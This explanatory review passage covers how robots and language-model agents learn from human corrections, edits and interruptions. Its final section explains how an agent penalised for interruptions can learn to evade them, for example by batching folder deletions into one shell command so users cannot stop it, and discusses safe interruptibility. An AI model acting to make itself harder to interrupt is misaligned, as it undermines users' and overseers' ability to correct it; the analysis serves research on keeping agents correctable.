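The robot now plans a new path with the new weights. Because it has learned that the person wants the cup low, it will also lower the cup over a second table that it hasn't reached yet. Adopting the bent path instead would change the movement only near the push.

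Losey and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a JACO2 arm. The arm began each task with a wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the correct path and asked them to correct the arm with as little effort as possible. Each participant did every task twice with the arm learning from corrections and twice with it springing back to its original path.

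With the learning arm, participants used less force, pushed for less time and got closer to the desired result. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other arm. But they didn't find it more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". An arm that replans its whole movement after one push needs to show what it has changed, for the same reason an autopilot does.

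The tasks were easy to learn from because only one feature in each was wrong and the robot's objective already included that feature.

### When one push changes too much

In the worked example, the person wanted the cup lower and didn't mean to tilt it. The arm turned slightly as they pushed, so the robot also reduced the weight on keeping the cup upright. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. After a few such pushes, the robot might carry the cup low but spill the coffee, and the person would have to correct the tilt as well.

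One remedy is to update only the feature that changed most. In the example, closeness to the table still rises to 0.40, but uprightness stays at 0.50. With a simulated person whose pushes were inaccurate, this rule reduced the average number of corrections from 5.24 to 3.56.

The results with real people were less clear. Twelve participants corrected the JACO2 in two tasks. In one it carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, updating one at a time produced a more accurate final objective. When only the height was wrong, updating one at a time protected the cup's angle but learned the height less accurately than updating everything at once, possibly because some pushes turned the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot updated the angle and discarded the intended height correction.

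Participants thought the one-feature rule interpreted their corrections better and left them with fewer mistakes to undo, but it didn't significantly reduce how hard or how long they pushed.

### When no known feature explains the push

Both rules assume that the robot's objective already includes the feature the person cares about. Suppose it includes the cup's height but not its angle, and someone twists the gripper to straighten the cup. The twist also moves the cup down a little, so the robot wrongly learns that the person wants the cup lower.

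Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot check whether the push was an efficient way to change the features it knows about. Their confidence measure is

β = k / [2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where u is the actual push and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The constants k and λ stand for the number of joint torques a person can affect and how much people dislike effort. If a push of 3 units would have been enough and the person used 4, the difference in brackets is 16 − 9 = 7. If they used 10, it is 91, so the robot's confidence is 13 times lower. Most of that effort was probably meant to change something else.

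The robot converts β into a probability p that a known feature explains the push. It learns how to do this from earlier pushes for which the researchers knew what people were trying to correct. The update is then

θ′ = θ − α · p · [Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)]

The sign is now negative because Bobu and colleagues' robot minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. If the feature is height above the table and a push reduces it from 0.7 to 0.3, the difference is −0.4. The two minus signs cancel, so the penalty on height rises and the robot learns the same thing as before. With α at 0.5, the penalty rises by 0.2 if p is 1 but only 0.02 if p is 0.1. In the full version, p also depends on how well the new weights fit the push, so the robot has to solve for p and the weights together.

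In a study with twelve people, having the robot disregard pushes it couldn't explain significantly reduced errors when participants corrected a feature missing from the robot's model. When the feature was in the model, the method performed about as well as ordinary learning. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't feel that the robot understood them better. This is unsurprising, because a robot that disregards a push meant to correct a cup's angle will still carry the cup at the wrong angle.

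Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could ask for clarification or, in some settings, dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing it is sensible when the robot is deciding what to learn but risky when it is deciding whether to stop, because someone whose sleeve has caught in the gripper may pull in a way that no feature about cups and tables can explain. Low confidence should therefore keep the robot from changing its weights but not from pausing.

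The measure can also assign high confidence to a wrong explanation when two features change together. In a related test, participants guided the arm through whole movements that kept the cup away from their bodies. Some of these paths also avoided a laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the person, so it inferred with high confidence that the participants were protecting the laptop. More varied examples would help separate the two explanations.

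### Corrections that only make sense together

A person correcting a robot sometimes has to make one thing worse to fix another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. A robot that learns from each push separately concludes from the first that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

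Their method scores a whole sequence of K corrections against each possible objective:

D = Σ aᴷ⁻ᵗ · R(ξₜ, θ) − γ · Σ ‖uₜ‖²

R(ξₜ, θ) is the reward of the path after correction t, and the factor a can give earlier paths less weight. The second sum subtracts the effort of the pushes, scaled by γ. For each possible objective, the robot compares D with the highest value the same number of corrections could have achieved. The objective is plausible if the person's corrections come close to that value. The first push may look bad by itself but still belong to the best sequence available to someone who can move only one arm at a time.

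Nine people corrected the two arms, and the robot had to choose between three possible objectives. It was right 82 per cent of the time when it used the whole sequence of pushes, 53 per cent when it used only the final path and 31 per cent when it treated each push separately. Guessing would give 33 per cent. The final path was less informative because it still contained stretches where the bag was out of shape. In a simpler simulation with a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole sequence.

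Edits to code have the same problem. A programmer moving a function to another file may first delete it from the original file. If an agent learns from the deletion before the function reappears, it will conclude that the programmer didn't want the function at all.

### What the moment of intervention reveals

The robot may be able to learn from when a person steps in, as well as from how they change its movement. Suppose the arm is carrying a block and someone grabs the arm. They might want the block to go in either the blue hole or the green one, and the direction of their first movement fits both equally well. If people who want blue intervene at that point 30 per cent of the time and people who want green do so 10 per cent of the time, the probability that this person wants blue rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

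In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this idea on 3,585 corrections, recorded as 120 people supervised a robot arm placing coloured shapes into matching holes. They trained a neural network to predict when people would intervene, using features such as whether the arm was moving directly towards the goal and how smoothly it moved. It predicted interventions better than a network that used only the efficiency of the path, which suggests that people respond to more than one aspect of a robot's movement.

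The researchers then tried to infer the goal from the start of each correction. Combining the timing with where the person grasped the arm and how they first moved it worked better than either source alone, as long as corrections from the last tenth of the movement were left out. With those included, adding the timing made the inference worse. By then the arm was often close to the goal, so the person's grip already showed where they wanted it to go.

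Timing also didn't help in another application, which inferred the precise goal from where people released the arm. People usually let go very close to the correct hole, so there was little for timing to add. Timing is therefore most useful early in a correction, before the person has shown what they want. These tests used recorded data, so they don't show whether a robot could use the prediction to help someone in real time.

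A robot can also learn from the absence of an intervention. Wang and colleagues describe work by Spencer and others that treats the moment of intervention as a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. If a person lets a robot arm approach a laptop and grabs the arm when it is 10 cm away, the robot can infer that 20 cm was acceptable and 10 cm wasn't. This method gives the robot many more examples than corrections alone, but it depends on the person watching and reacting in time. If they took half a second to react while the arm was moving at 20 cm per second, they may have objected when it was still 20 cm away.

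### Why people correct good robots sooner

People apply different boundaries to different robots. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised 64 attempts by a robot to place shapes in holes. The robot's planned movement would have succeeded 75 per cent of the time for half the participants and 25 per cent for the rest. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections, but its movements followed a fixed plan.

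When the robot's movements were direct or made its goal clear, people stepped in sooner with the better robot than with the worse one. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot and give it more time. With direct movements, people typically stepped in with 14 per cent of the path left for the better robot and 5 per cent for the worse one. They also needlessly corrected 9.8 per cent of the better robot's successful movements, compared with 2.0 per cent of the worse robot's. But they missed only 2.8 per cent of the better robot's failures, compared with 11.3 per cent of the worse robot's. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

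At these rates, a correction becomes weaker evidence of a mistake as a robot improves. In 64 attempts, the better robot would receive about 16 necessary corrections and 5 needless ones, so almost a quarter of its corrections would be needless. For the worse robot, the share would be below 1 per cent. A robot that kept learning at the same rate from every push could gradually unlearn good behaviour.

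The paper's own rates of missed corrections imply that about 1 per cent of the better robot's uncorrected movements would be failures, compared with 26 per cent of the worse robot's, mainly because the worse robot fails so often. The paper instead reports 7 and 4 per cent, which don't fit those rates, and advises treating silence as less reliable approval of a competent robot. A robot that often fails should be especially cautious about treating silence as approval.

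### Learning from edits and follow-up messages

Language-model agents receive many corrections as text. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for learning from users' edits to an agent's drafts. If a user changes a draft substantially, the model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the edits, such as "bullet points, brief". The system stores this description with a record of the task. For each new task, it retrieves the descriptions from the most similar earlier tasks and adds a summary of them to the prompt.

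The method stores preferences without changing the language model itself, so it takes little compute, and a user can read a stored preference and correct it. It also limits where each preference applies, so a preference for informal emails to friends needn't affect reports to a manager.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing the user. Its drafts needed less editing than those from the alternatives they tried. But the simulated user edited a draft only if it broke a preference the researchers had chosen. Real users also correct facts, and their software may reformat a whole file when they save it. The system measures edits by the number of text fragments that changed, so automatic reformatting could look like a strong preference. A one-word edit that reversed the meaning could count as almost no change. The system also treats a nearly unchanged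 draft as confirmation of the preference it used, even if the user never read the draft.

When a user silently reverts a coding agent's edit, the agent could store a note of what happened, such as "This user reverted a time limit in `settings.py`." A rule like "never edit settings files" goes far beyond that evidence, so the agent could ask the user before turning the note into a rule.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, change the model itself, using the messages that people send after an answer. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and requests only "yes" or "no". The model answers with a full sentence and the user objects. The method puts the objection into the model's prompt and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word) of its original answer. The learning signal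 for token i is

Aᵢ = log P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

where x is the conversation before the answer, yᵢ the token and o the user's next message. If the objection reduces a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the signal is −1.39, and training makes that token less likely in similar conversations. A token that becomes more probable gets a positive signal. In the example, training can discourage the unnecessary words without discouraging the "yes".

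The researchers trained several models on about 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained feedback. One model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised its score to 84.5, but its performance on difficult mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. The signal was close to zero when the next message had nothing to do with the answer, such as when a request for an email was followed by "What is 27*4?"

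This filters out changes of subject, but it doesn't show why a user objected. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to teach a model unsafe behaviour. A user who repeatedly objects to warnings could train the model to leave them out. Interruptions carry a similar risk. Someone who types "stop, I'll take it from here" may have been happy with the work, but the model could still learn that it should have acted differently.

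### How a system can learn to avoid interruptions

A simpler approach is to penalize the agent every time a user interrupts. The agent can then improve its score by doing better work, but also by making itself harder to interrupt.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for completing a set of deletions but loses 5 instead if the user interrupts. When it deletes the folders one at a time, users interrupt 30 per cent of the time, so its average score is 0.7 · 10 − 0.3 · 5 = 5.5. If it puts all the deletions into one shell command, users manage to interrupt only 5 per cent of the time, and the average rises to 9.25. Training would favour the single command even if users objected to the deletions just as often.

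Removing the penalty isn't enough. The averages would then be 7 and 9.5, so the single command would still score higher, because an interrupted job earns nothing. An agent trained on the scores from SWE-Together or SWE-WhatIf might likewise learn to discourage objections, because those scores fall when a simulated user has to send more corrections or messages. The scores are still useful for comparing agents.

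In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong proposed a condition called safe interruptibility. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's behaviour with another policy, such as standing still. The agent is safely interruptible if it still eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

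Whether an agent meets this condition depends on how it learns. For example, suppose a cleaning robot can take a short route through an office, worth 10 points, or a detour, worth 8. Staff in the office stop it half the time, and a stopped run is worth 0. A method that averages the actual outcomes values the office route at 5, so the robot learns to take the detour and avoid the staff. Q-learning, a standard method that values each situation by the best action available there, still values the office route at 10, because an interruption changes what the robot does without changing the value of the best action it could have taken.

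Q-learning qualifies only if the robot explores enough. The robot has to complete the office route sometimes to learn what the route is worth, so the theory limits how often interruptions can succeed early in training and lets their success rate approach 100% over time. That is acceptable in a simulation but not for a real emergency stop, which has to work from the first day. The guarantee also applies to what the agent learns in the long run, and a real agent may cause harm well before then.

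The result also assumes that the learning method can distinguish an interruption from the ordinary consequences of the agent's actions. If the training log records an interrupted job as a failure with no points, even Q-learning will learn to avoid the situations that led to the interruption. Developers often train language models on the score of a whole attempt, without estimating the value of each action as Q-learning does, so the result doesn't automatically apply to these models.

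Even where it works, safe interruptibility is designed to discard the information that makes corrections useful. Suppose staff stop the cleaning robot because it is scratching the floor, but scratches don't affect its score. The robot won't resist being stopped, but it will keep choosing the same route because it doesn't learn why people stop it.

A designer can try to get both benefits by learning from what the correction says about the task while keeping the interruption itself out of the score. The cleaning robot could ask about the floor, learn that scratches are bad and give scratching the same penalty whether or not anyone is there to stop it. For the agent deleting folders, the developer could leave interrupted runs out of the average score and use the user's explanation to label the wrong deletions. But leaving those runs out creates another bias, because users often interrupt the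 worst runs. The developer therefore also has to check a sample of uninterrupted runs for the same mistakes, including runs where the agent put everything into one command.
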